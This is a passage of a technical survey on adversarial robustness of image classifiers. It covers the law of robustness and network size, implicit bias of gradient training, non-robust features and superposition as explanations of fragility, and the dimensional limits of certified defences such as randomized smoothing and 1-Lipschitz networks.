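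Peter considers log-concave distributions, a family of single-peaked distributions that includes the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on any convex shape. Their tails can be heavier than a Gaussian's, but the rate √(nd/p) still holds, up to a factor that grows slowly with d. The proof requires p times a logarithmic factor to be at most 61n, and Peter shows that some limit of this kind is unavoidable. For larger networks, Bubeck and Sellke prove a weaker bound, L ≥ n√d/p, which would allow a constant L with only n√d parameters. For 50,000 inputs in 3,072 dimensions, that is 2.8 million parameters, compared with nd = 154 million under the stronger bound.

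Peter also allows each input to depend on the previous one, as in a Markov chain. The rate stays the same, but the theorem requires more examples when the influence of earlier inputs fades more slowly. For data in several clusters, the average of the clusters' isoperimetry constants can replace the worst one.

### Classifiers and other losses

The original law applies to squared error, but most classifiers are trained on cross-entropy. Das, Batra and Srivastava extended it in 2025 to Bregman divergences, a family of losses that includes both. According to Peter, their lower bound on L for predictors with K outputs shrinks in proportion to 1/K. Peter's version for squared error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√K, so 1,000 outputs reduce the bound by a factor of about 32 instead of 1,000.

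A classifier's Lipschitz constant is also somewhat arbitrary. Doubling all of a network's scores doubles L but leaves every label and every margin unchanged. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore replace L with the average margin, the mean ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary. They assume isoperimetry and a finite class of classifiers, and let p be the natural logarithm of the number of classifiers in it. If a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest error that any member of the class achieves on new data, then in high dimensions its average margin is at most about

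√(p/(nd)).

A large average margin therefore also takes about nd parameters. This rate requires mild conditions on the shape of the regions. Without them, von Berg and colleagues prove only a bound of p/(n√d), which would allow a large margin with n√d parameters.

A network with real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class. For such classes, the theorem limits only the average score gap divided by the Lipschitz constant. This ratio is a lower bound on the average margin, so a small ratio does not prove that the margin is small. In practice, computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, so the class is finite and p is at most 0.69 times the total number of bits.

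Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with widths from 128 to 2,048 units, until each network fitted at least 99% of the training data. They estimated each margin by increasing the size of the attack until the predicted label changed. Wider networks had larger average margins, but the growth levelled off at the largest widths. The same happened in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. These results agree with the law but don't confirm its rate, because the law sets only an upper limit on the margin, and training may not come close to it.

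### Networks with unlimited weights

Step 4 of the proof rounds the parameters to a grid, which works only if they lie in a limited range. Bubeck and Sellke show, using a three-layer network, that the law can fail without this limit.

The network has a single adjustable parameter a. The coordinate planes divide a sphere in d dimensions into 2^d cells, one for each pattern of plus and minus signs, so there are 2^(2^d) ways to label each cell 1 or −1. For each labeling, Bubeck and Sellke construct a function with a Lipschitz constant of order d^(3/2) that matches the labels except in thin strips near the cell walls. By the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, any continuous function of several variables is a combination of sums and functions of one variable, so a two-layer network can compute each of these functions. The third layer uses a to select one of them.

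With up to 2^d/100 random inputs, most inputs land in a cell of their own. Some value of a then gives the right label to at least three-quarters of the inputs, whatever the labels are. In 30 dimensions, this works for about ten million inputs with an L of order 164, while the law with p = 1 would require an L of about 18,000. The network can do this because a single number with no limit on its digits can hold any amount of information. In 30 dimensions, a may have more than 300 million digits. The example also relies on a very complicated activation function that Bubeck and Sellke don't know how to write explicitly.

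Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that for a two-layer network with m hidden units, L is at least about √(n/m), however large the weights are. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves this up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise-linear networks, if the inputs are Gaussian or uniform on a sphere.

The proof counts functions instead of weights. Each ReLU unit creates a kink along a flat boundary, where the slope of the network's output changes abruptly. Shmalo first merges all units that share the same boundary. At a typical point on one of the remaining boundaries, the other units have no kink, so they cannot cancel the change in slope. If the whole function is L-Lipschitz, that change is at most 2L. Any L-Lipschitz network of ReLU units therefore has an equivalent description with moderate coefficients, to which the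 rounding argument applies. The argument fails for inputs on a circle, where each boundary meets the circle in only two points and kinks can cancel. The conjecture remains open for smooth activation functions, except in very narrow networks.

The table compares the main versions of the bound. The last column gives the size at which each bound stops ruling out a constant L, or a constant average margin, for 50,000 inputs in 3,072 dimensions. These sizes omit constant and logarithmic factors.

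| Result | Assumption about the inputs | Bound | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Sellke | Isoperimetry | L ≥ √(nd/p) | 154 million parameters |
| Bubeck and Sellke | A weaker condition that allows heavier tails | L ≥ n√d/p | 2.8 million parameters |
| Wu, Huang and Zhang | Any bounded distribution | L ≥ √(n/p) | 50,000 parameters |
| Von Berg and colleagues | Isoperimetry | Average margin ≤ √(p/(nd)) | 154 million parameters |
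| Shmalo | Gaussian, or uniform on a sphere | L ≥ √(n/m) | 50,000 hidden units |

### From smoothness to robust accuracy

A small network that fits noise must be steep somewhere, but the steep region may be far from most inputs, so the law doesn't show that attacks usually succeed. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the labels and still have an exponentially small average squared gradient. The average margin of von Berg and colleagues is closer to robust accuracy, though a few inputs with large margins can keep the average high even when many inputs have small ones.

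The number of parameters needed also depends on how far the attacker can move an input. A function that equals 1 or −1 at the training inputs keeps its sign within a distance of 1/L of each one. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by eight brightness steps moves it by 1.74, or 0.031 once we rescale the cube to a diameter of 1. A function with an L of 32 is therefore smooth enough to resist this attack. If images filled the cube and the constants were 1, the law would allow this L with about 150,000 parameters, or three per training image. The figure of nd applies only to changes about as large as the distances between inputs.

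The bound on the average margin also allows a margin larger than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. With one parameter per example, the limit is about 1/√d, which is about 1 in ordinary pixel distances.

The law also does not imply that a large network will be robust. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network, as do von Berg and colleagues. Random-feature models, which keep their random first layer fixed and train only the output weights, stay highly sensitive to small input changes however many units they have. In certain models that approximate a network by its behaviour near its starting weights, about nd parameters are enough for robustness.

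Bubeck and Sellke describe the link between smooth fitting and robustness on new data as a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies it for squared error. If a function with Lipschitz constant L has training error e without an attack, changing each input by a distance of at most ρ can raise that error to at most (√e + Lρ)². Its error on new data is at least the noise variance σ², with or without an attack. For σ² = 0.25, e = 0.04, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the training error under attack is at most 0.09, which is at least 0.16 below the error on new data. This gap comes from the noise, not the attack, and the guaranteed gap is larger (0.21) when ρ is zero.

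More and colleagues derive lower bounds on L from such gaps. Over all smooth functions, they recover the rate n^(1/d). Their bound for functions with a small loss under attack also depends on ρ, but with the constants in their proof, it is nontrivial only if the number of examples is exponential in d. None of their bounds contain p, so the bounds don't show how large a network has to be to withstand attacks on new data.

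### Network size when the classes are separated

Photographs have little label noise, so bounds for noiseless, well-separated classes may be more relevant. Bubeck and Sellke cite a theorem by Gao and colleagues about families of networks that can robustly fit any labels on any n well-separated inputs. The VC dimension of such a family, the largest number of inputs on which it can produce every possible labelling, is at least of order nd. This confirms the nd rule without noise, but only for families that must fit every labelling.

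Li, Jin and colleagues proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning Is Difficult* (2022) that being robust on new inputs can take far more parameters than being robust on the training set. For some well-separated classes, even with a flat boundary between them, a ReLU network needs a size exponential in the input dimension d to achieve low robust error on new inputs. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the necessary size is exponential in k instead.

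The lookup-table task of Prach and Lampert, from the section on sphere packing, shows how this can happen. A robust classifier for this task has to encode all 2^(d−1) entries of the table. In 100 dimensions, most such tables require about 4 × 10^28 parameters of 16 bits each, and even 90% robust accuracy would require about half as many. To be robust on n training examples, the network has to encode only n entries. An arbitrary table is an extreme case, because its entries have no pattern that a smaller network could use.

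Khoury and Hadfield-Menell try to bound a classifier's size using the shape of its decision boundary. A plane can separate two concentric circles, however narrow the gap between them, if the squared length of the input is added as a third coordinate. A ReLU network can't compute a square exactly, so its boundary consists of straight segments that have to fit between the circles. With radii 1 and 1.3, each segment covers at most 79 degrees, so the boundary needs at least five segments. With radii 1 and 1.01, it needs at least 23.

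For spheres, the number of flat pieces grows exponentially with the dimension. If the radii are 1 and 1.3, each piece fits inside a cap with an angular radius of 39.7 degrees as seen from the centre. In 500 dimensions such a cap covers less than one part in 10^97 of the sphere, so the boundary has more than 10^97 pieces, each in a different linear region of the network.

The network doesn't have to be exponentially large, because each added unit can double the number of regions. A network can approximate the square of each coordinate with straight segments that meet at kinks 0.035 apart, add up the results, and compare the total with a threshold. In 500 dimensions, this takes fewer than 40,000 ReLU units in one hidden layer, and the classifier withstands every ℓ2 change up to 0.1, two-thirds of the best possible margin. The eight-layer ReLU network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on these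 spheres had 29 million parameters, so a shortage of parameters does not explain its errors.

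## Why does training not find the robust classifiers that the geometry permits?

The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained on the two spheres had enough data and parameters to be robust, but ordinary training still left them fragile. Many settings of a large network's weights fit the same training data, and every training method tends to reach some of these settings more than others. This tendency is called the method's implicit bias. Researchers have proved that, for some simple datasets, it leads to a fragile network even though a robust one exists.

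### A wide margin in the wrong space

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied m training points in d dimensions, each of length √d and nearly perpendicular to the others, with labels 1 and −1. Any two points are about √(2d) apart, so the classes are well separated. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can classify these points robustly by using one hidden unit per point, with a threshold that keeps the unit inactive except near that point. Changing this network's answer on a training point requires moving it an ℓ2 distance of about √d/4 or more.

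Training finds a much less robust network. If both labels are common and m is not too large, an input change of order √(d/m) is enough to flip the trained network's output on any training point. The length of this change does not grow with the dimension when m is proportional to d, which is possible if the points are close enough to perpendicular. The same change works for every point, apart from its sign, and it points along the sum of all points labelled 1 minus the sum of all points labelled −1. The result holds for any number of hidden units and any starting weights, as long as training reaches a low enough loss.

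The proof builds on a theorem about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once a network of this kind fits all its training data, further training makes the weights grow, and their proportions approach those of a stationary point of this problem: minimise the sum of the squared weights while giving every training point a score of at least 1 for the correct label. The stationary point may not be the best solution. For a linear classifier with weights w, small weights guarantee a wide margin, because the boundary is at least 1/‖w‖ from every training point, but this guarantee does not hold for a network with a hidden layer.

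Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with d points, each on its own coordinate axis at distance √d from the origin, half of them labelled 1. The first two networks in the table come from their example. The third reduces the weights further by using one hidden unit per class. All figures are for d = 3,072. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number does not change the output, so the table gives the smallest sum that such rescaling allows.

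| Hidden units | Sum of squared weights | Shortest change that brings the score to zero |
|---|---|---|
| One per point, with a threshold | 6,148 | 27.7 |
| One per point, without a threshold | 111 | 1.4 |
| One per class | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The thresholds make the first network robust, but they require large weights. Without thresholds, each unit responds even when its coordinate is very small. An attacker can then add 0.036 to each of the 1,536 coordinates that count towards the wrong label, and together these small changes cancel the correct score of 1. The quantity that training minimises is about 55 and 2,000 times smaller for the two fragile networks than for the robust one.

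Vardi and colleagues ran simulations with random points in 100 to 1,000 dimensions. Moving the training points along a single direction, by a distance well below √d, flipped the network's answer on at least 92% of them. This happened even with many more points than the theorem covers, and widening the network from 100 to 8,000 hidden units made almost no difference. However, they trained these networks until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, far beyond ordinary practice, because the theorem describes only the limit of very long training.

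### One direction for many clusters

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result from training points to new inputs. The data form k bell-shaped clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d, and each class consists of several clusters. A trained network classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, but a change of order √(d/k) changes its classification of nearly all of them. A network with k hidden units could withstand changes of up to √d/8. When the clusters are tight, the nearest-neighbour rule also withstands changes of order √d using the same training data, so the data contain enough information for robust classification.

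Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, work out the margins exactly for K clusters with perpendicular centres of length 1. They conjecture that a trained ReLU network adds an input's components along the centres of the first class and subtracts those along the centres of the second. An input at a centre of the first class has one component of 1 and the rest 0, so its score is 1. With 100 clusters, an attacker can bring the score to zero by shifting each component by 0.01 in the direction that lowers it. This change has length 0.1, or 1/√K in general.

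Suppose the network instead squares each positive component before adding. The attacker's components of 0.01 contribute only 0.0001 each. This classifier withstands changes of up to 0.71, half the distance between two centres, and no classifier can do better. Both classifiers are accurate on unaltered inputs if the clusters are tight enough, so accuracy alone is no reason to prefer the robust one.

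Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Averaging* that gradient descent reaches the averaging solution in a similar setting. They start from small random weights, keep the output weights fixed, and show that each hidden unit's weights approach an average of cluster centres in nearly equal proportions. Their proof covers a finite number of training steps, so it doesn't depend on the limit of very long training.

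The conditions of these theorems are strict. If the centres are exactly perpendicular and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, Frei and colleagues' assumptions require about 1.4 million dimensions for two clusters. In 3,072 dimensions, they allow nine clusters if the noise is about 55 times smaller, and about 300 if there is almost no noise. The simulations with random points suggest that the effect begins in far fewer dimensions than the theorems require. All three proofs also assume one hidden layer and nearly perpendicular clusters, which photographs may not form.

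### Changing what training finds

On the cluster data, a different activation function may be enough to make training find the robust solution. Min and Vidal raise each ReLU's output to a power p and divide it by the length of the unit's weights to the power p − 1. For an input of length 1, this multiplies the ordinary ReLU output by

cos^(p−1)(angle between the input and the unit's weights).

Suppose a class has 50 clusters. The average of their centres has a cosine of 1/√50, or 0.14, with each centre. With p = 3, a unit pointing along the average therefore responds to each cluster with a fiftieth of its ordinary output, while a unit pointing at a single centre responds to that cluster at full strength. This encourages units to align with individual clusters during training.

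Min and Vidal conjecture that training then finds the robust classifier if p is at least 3 but not too large. When p is very large, nearly all outputs vanish, and so do the gradients needed for training. They support the conjecture with partial theorems and simulations, and report that the new activation also made shallow networks much more robust on real datasets.

Li and colleagues keep the ReLU but change the labels. They train the network to identify each input's cluster, and then merge the clusters into the two original classes. They prove that the resulting classifier withstands changes of order √d, the best possible rate. Training with only class labels does not require the network to distinguish between clusters in the same class. More detailed labels also improved robustness in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even without adversarial training.

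### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to erase

In these cluster examples, a network can be robust without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue that robustness does reduce accuracy when it requires a network to ignore patterns that help predict the label. Ordinary training rewards the use of any such pattern, including what they call non-robust features, which are so faint that a small change to the input can reverse them.

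Their main evidence is the relabelling experiment described in the section on low-dimensional surfaces, in which a network trained only on altered images with wrong labels still classified many unaltered images correctly.

To see how this can happen, suppose, as in an earlier example, that two classes have means of ±2 in one coordinate and ±0.05 in the other 3,071, with noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate.

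1. An attacker shifts every coordinate by 0.1 towards the other class. The strong coordinate's mean only falls from 2 to 1.9, but each faint one goes from 0.05 to −0.05. The most accurate classifier for the original data now gives the wrong answer on 87% of inputs.
2. Each altered input gets the label of the other class. The faint coordinates now agree with the new labels, and the strong coordinate contradicts them.
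3. The best classifier for the relabelled data therefore uses the faint coordinates correctly and the strong one backwards. On unaltered inputs, it is right 88% of the time, although every label it was trained on was wrong.

The new network would have learned nothing useful about unaltered images if adversarial changes all pointed in directions unrelated to the classes, so the experiment suggests that at least some of them point from one class towards another. In the calculation, the faint coordinates together contribute more to the ℓ2 distance between the class averages than the strong one does (5.5 against 4), but an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 can erase their entire contribution.

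Prach and Lampert's experiments provide independent evidence that photographs contain such signals. In them, a network reached 85% accuracy using only components that account for 2% of the variance. The relabelling experiment alone is less conclusive, because the dimpled manifold model also predicts its result.

On this account, ordinary training achieves its objective of reducing errors on unaltered inputs. In the example, a classifier that ignores the faint coordinates is more robust but makes more of these errors. The account also overlaps with the averaging results. In the data of Frei and colleagues, an input has a component of about √d along its own cluster's centre but only about √(d/k) along the combined direction that the fragile network uses. That direction is a non-robust feature because it predicts the label almost perfectly but is easy to reverse.

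### Superposition

The third explanation concerns how networks store features internally. A hidden layer with m units can represent at most m features in perpendicular directions. Networks often seem to represent many more, using directions that are only roughly perpendicular, which is called superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with each vᵢ of length 1, then reading out feature j gives

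aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ) over all other features i.

This sum, called interference, usually stays small because only a few features are active in any natural input, and the network can use thresholds to suppress what remains. An attacker can instead activate many features slightly, choosing the sign of each activation so that the contributions to the interference add up.

Interference depends on how crowded the layer is. For n features in m dimensions, however their directions are arranged, the sum of (vᵢ·vⱼ)² over all i, including i = j, is at least n/m when averaged over j. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, this minimum is 5. A change of length 1 in the feature strengths can therefore typically move a readout by at least about √5, or 2.2, compared with 1 if the directions were perpendicular. This calculation leaves out the thresholds.

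Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in a toy model that compresses a list of features into fewer hidden units and then reconstructs the list. When fewer features were active at a time, the model stored more features per dimension, and its vulnerability to attack rose more than threefold. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated this experiment and found a correlation of 0.99 between vulnerability and the number of features per dimension.

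They then used a standard gradient attack on models with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. The robust models were often less vulnerable than expected from this number alone, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well.

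Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real network, so they tested only whether robustness affects it. They took ImageNet networks that had been adversarially trained with different budgets and fitted sparse autoencoders, which approximate each hidden state using a small number of features. The autoencoders reconstructed the hidden states of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. But adversarial training may cause a network to stop representing faint features. The network would then have fewer features to store, and less superposition would be a by-product of robustness rather than its cause.

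They also found that PGD attacks raised the number of active features in the last stage of a network from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. The comparison doesn't include random noise, so we can't tell how much of the increase is specific to attacks.

### Removing superposition

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) designed a task in which they could remove superposition completely. Each input lists pieces of evidence for k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network compresses the list into m numbers and computes a score for each class from them. They can recalculate the correct answer after any change to the input, so they can tell whether an attack has caused a real error.

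The best attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to vᵢ·(v₂ − v₁). For example, suppose m = 2, v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (1, −1)/√2. The attack then lowers the evidence for class 1 by one unit, raises it for class 2 by one unit, and lowers it for class 3 by 1.41 units. The evidence for class 3 changes the most, even though it doesn't affect whether class 1 or class 2 has more evidence. If v₃ pointed midway between v₁ and v₂, the attack would not change the evidence for class 3.

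PGD attacks closely matched the predicted directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, its class directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Robust accuracy was 87% with ten classes in five dimensions but 11% with eight classes in two, so a harder task does not explain the difference.

The arrangement of the features also affected whether attacks transferred between networks. When the pieces of evidence were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement every time, 98% transferred.

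Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They predicted how an attack meant to move an image from one class to another would change the scores of the remaining classes, and compared the predictions with the actual changes. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

| Dimensions of the narrow layer | Correlation between predicted and actual effects | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
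|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Interference therefore predicts the form of the attacks well when the layer is narrow. But widening the layer to ten dimensions, enough for ten perpendicular class directions, barely improves robust accuracy. Of the images that each network classifies correctly without an attack, the share it still classifies correctly under attack falls from 20% to 15%. So superposition of the classes in the last layer is not the main reason these networks are fragile, though features in earlier layers may still interfere. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

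### When finding the robust classifier is computationally hard

Under all the explanations so far, a better training method might still find a robust classifier. The exception is Bubeck and colleagues' artificial task, described in the first section, which rules this out for any method that learns only from averages over the data, as gradient descent does.

A variant of Prach and Lampert's lookup-table task shows where such difficulty can come from. Each input has 100 coordinates that are randomly 1 or −1, and a tiny extra coordinate whose sign is the label. The label is also the product of those random coordinates that are on a secret list. As in the original task, reading the extra coordinate gives perfect accuracy but no robustness, while a learner given the secret list can classify robustly by multiplying the listed coordinates.

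There are 2^100 possible lists, and each training example rules out about half of the wrong ones. About 110 examples are therefore almost certain to identify the right list, but checking every list would take far too long. Averages over the data don't help either, because a list with a single mistake predicts the label no better than a coin toss. Gradient descent depends on partial progress, and here nothing indicates that a list is nearly right.

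This task is hard only for methods that use averages. Another method treats each example as a linear equation in the unknown list and solves the system quickly. That method fails if a fixed share of the labels is flipped at random, and nobody knows an efficient replacement. There is no direct evidence that the information needed for robustness is hard to extract from photographs in this way.

### Which explanations conflict?

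Unlike the other explanations, computational hardness implies that every efficient method should fail. On the cluster data, gradient descent succeeds when given more detailed labels, so hardness is not the obstacle there. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks have a robust accuracy near zero at the usual ℓ∞ budget, and adversarial training has raised it to 74%. Adversarial training also relies on gradients, so hardness can't explain most of the robust accuracy that ordinary networks lack. Hardness or a shortage of data could still explain the gap between 74% and the roughly 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for people.

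Non-robust features and superposition are compatible explanations as long as neither is taken to be the only cause. Stevinson and colleagues made models trained on the same kind of task fragile or robust by changing the number of hidden dimensions, which a purely data-based account can't explain. But a linear classifier that uses faint coordinates is fragile even though it has no hidden features to interfere with each other. In a deep network, both can contribute, since a faint pattern in the image may activate the interfering features.

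The implicit bias towards averaging does not require superposition either. In the proofs, the cluster centres are nearly perpendicular and the network can have any number of hidden units, but training still merges the clusters. Random starting weights and unused input directions cause weaknesses that can add to any of these effects.

The accounts differ on whether a stronger penalty on large weights should help. Melamed and colleagues expect it to reduce vulnerability in directions the data don't use. Stevinson and colleagues found that a stronger penalty also squeezes the network's features into fewer dimensions. When they increased the penalty on CIFAR-10 networks without a narrow layer, the number of principal components holding 95% of the variance in the final features fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects of attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest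 that ordinary regularisation may make networks more vulnerable. However, the correlation measures how strongly interference shapes the attacks and doesn't measure how often they succeed.

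## How does dimension limit the robustness that can be proved?

Researchers measured the 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with attacks, so a better attack could lower it. A better attack can't lower an accuracy that has been certified, but a certificate has to cover every change within the budget, including changes that no known attack would find. For large image networks, researchers obtain certificates mainly by averaging a network's answers over random noise added to the input or by limiting how quickly the network's output can change as the input changes.

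### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one, called the base classifier. The new classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, labels each copy with the base classifier, and returns the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out how far an attacker can move the picture without changing the returned label.

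Suppose the base classifier labels a share p of the noisy copies "cat", where p is more than half. If the attacker moves the picture by an ℓ2 distance r, the noisy copies move with it.

1. We know only that the "cat" region contains a share p of the original cloud, so we have to assume the region that loses the most when the cloud moves.
2. Points far behind the picture, opposite to the direction of movement, lose the largest fraction of their probability. The worst region therefore consists of the points farthest back, up to a total share of p. It is a half-space whose flat boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of the original picture.
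3. After the move, the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r ahead of the picture, so the region contains a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) of the copies. "Cat" still wins if this is more than half.

The label is therefore safe for every change shorter than

σΦ⁻¹(p).

This radius is the largest that can be guaranteed without more information about the base classifier, because for any longer change, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same p whose vote changes. Ford and colleagues estimate the distance to the nearest error with the same formula, using p = 1 − μ. Their estimate requires a flat boundary, but the guarantee for the voting classifier holds for a boundary of any shape.

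For example, suppose σ is 0.25 and 99,000 of 100,000 copies get the same label. With 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, the certified radius is 0.57. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a typical length of 13.9, about 24 times the certified radius.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the radius is at most about 3.8σ, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. The certificate describes a vote over infinitely many copies, but the program can only sample a finite number. An attacker within the radius can still make the vote so close that the sample gives no clear winner, and the program then declines to answer.

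More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but hides more of the image. When Cohen and colleagues raised σ from 0.25 to 1 on ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% to 44%, even though they had trained the base classifiers on noisy images.

### What the radius means for each pixel

The formula for the ℓ2 radius does not contain the input dimension d, but d matters when the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget, because an ℓ2 radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. The last column of the table assumes that 99% of the noisy copies agree.

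| Input dimension | Guaranteed change per coordinate for an ℓ2 radius of 1 | ℓ2 radius needed for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | σ needed for that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.018, or 4.6 brightness steps | 1.74 | 0.75 |
| 150,528 | 0.0026, or 0.66 brightness steps | 12.2 | 5.2 |

At the larger size, the noise's standard deviation would be more than five times the difference between black and white. An ℓ2 radius of 1 is still useful there against other attacks, such as changing any 65,000 of the 150,528 values by one brightness step each.

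Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give natural guarantees in other norms. For the ℓ∞ norm, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, show that changing the noise cannot help much if each coordinate gets independent noise from the same symmetric, continuous distribution. Consider a base classifier that looks only at the sum of the coordinates. As with Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier, chosen changes add up in the sum while random noise largely cancels, so a change of about σ/√d per coordinate is enough to swing the vote. With two classes, no noise of this kind can certify an ℓ∞ radius above

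σ/√(2(1 − p)d).

For p = 99%, this is 7.1σ/√d, only about three times the radius for Gaussian noise. Some alternatives to Gaussian noise are much worse. For example, if the noise in each coordinate is uniform, the largest ℓ∞ radius shrinks like 1/d.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) also allow the noise in different pixels to be correlated. If a certificate has to work for every base classifier, the cloud of noisy copies must overlap heavily with the same cloud after any permitted shift. An ℓ∞ budget of ε permits at least d/2 mutually perpendicular shifts, each at least ε√(d/2) long in ℓ2 distance, so the noise must be widely spread in all these directions. They conclude that the variance of the noise has to grow in proportion to d in 99% of the pixels.

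The theorem gives the right growth rate, but its constants are loose. Suppose the certificate must cover every image whose winning label leads by more than 50 percentage points. For images with 150,528 values and a budget of 8/255, the theorem requires an average noise level of at least 0.6, while the Gaussian method needs 18.

### Is the barrier in the method or the problem?

The 1/√d barrier limits what smoothing can prove, even when a classifier is more robust than the certificate shows. Suppose one classifier applies a threshold to a single coordinate and another applies a threshold to the sum of all coordinates, and an image lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.4 from both boundaries. With σ = 0.25, each classifier gives 94.5% of the noisy copies the same label as the original image. Measured in ℓ∞, an attacker must change the image by 0.4 to fool the first classifier but, when d is 3,072, by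 only 0.007 to fool the second. A certificate based only on the share of votes cannot distinguish the two, so it can guarantee no more than 0.007 for either, although the first is 55 times as robust.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves a general form of this limit. A method that uses only the probabilities of the labels under noise cannot in general certify useful accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius above the order of 1/√d. This holds for every noise distribution, even one that changes from image to image, but not for methods that use other information about the network, such as its weights.

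Robustness can also be easier to prove on particular datasets. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures tolerate more noise. If each pixel of a small picture becomes a 4 by 4 block of copies, averaging each block divides the noise level by four. The larger picture can therefore tolerate four times as much noise, which makes up for the fourfold increase in √d.

Blum and colleagues tested the effect of image size by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 48 and 64 and raising σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The certified accuracy at each ℓ∞ radius stayed about the same. They take this as support for their theorem, since the noise had to grow with √d. The experiment also suggests that the extra noise need not reduce accuracy when the added pixels contain no new information. Photographs taken at high resolution contain fine detail that the noise would hide, so they probably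 benefit less from their larger size.

Smoothing can also ruin an accurate base classifier. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) gives an example in which two classes fill separate discs of radius 1. The base classifier answers "left" only inside the left disc, so it classifies every point correctly. But when σ is above about 0.85, fewer than half the noisy copies of any point land inside the left disc, so the vote always goes to "right". With balls of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, a σ of about 0.018 has the same effect, because the noise has a typical length of σ√d. A base classifier with a flat boundary halfway between the balls would avoid the problem.

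Głuch and Urbanke propose dividing the space at random into cells no wider than the gap between the classes, and giving each cell the label that the base classifier gives most often to data in it. An attack can then succeed only if it crosses a wall or if the cell has the wrong label. If the cells have width w, the chance that a wall comes within t of an input is at most

(8k + 4)t/w,

where k is the doubling dimension of the data. This means that 2^k balls of half the radius are enough to cover the data in any ball. The input dimension does not appear in the bound. However, if k were 28 for CIFAR-10, keeping this chance below 10% would take cells 2,280 times as wide as the attack. No two points of the cube are more than 55.4 apart, so the bound could cover only attacks shorter than 0.024.

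Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the dimension before smoothing. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) removes directions in which the data barely vary, so the attacker can no longer use them. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) smooths in lower-dimensional spaces and derives an ℓ2 certificate for the original image.

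### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

A certificate can also come from the network's weights. If each layer increases distances by at most some factor, the whole network increases them by at most the product of these factors. For an ordinary network, this product can far exceed the true maximum. For example, ten layers that each at most double distances give a bound of 1,024, but there may be no input change that every layer doubles.

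Designers therefore build 1-Lipschitz networks, in which no layer can increase distances. Many use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching or shrinking it. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is then 1.

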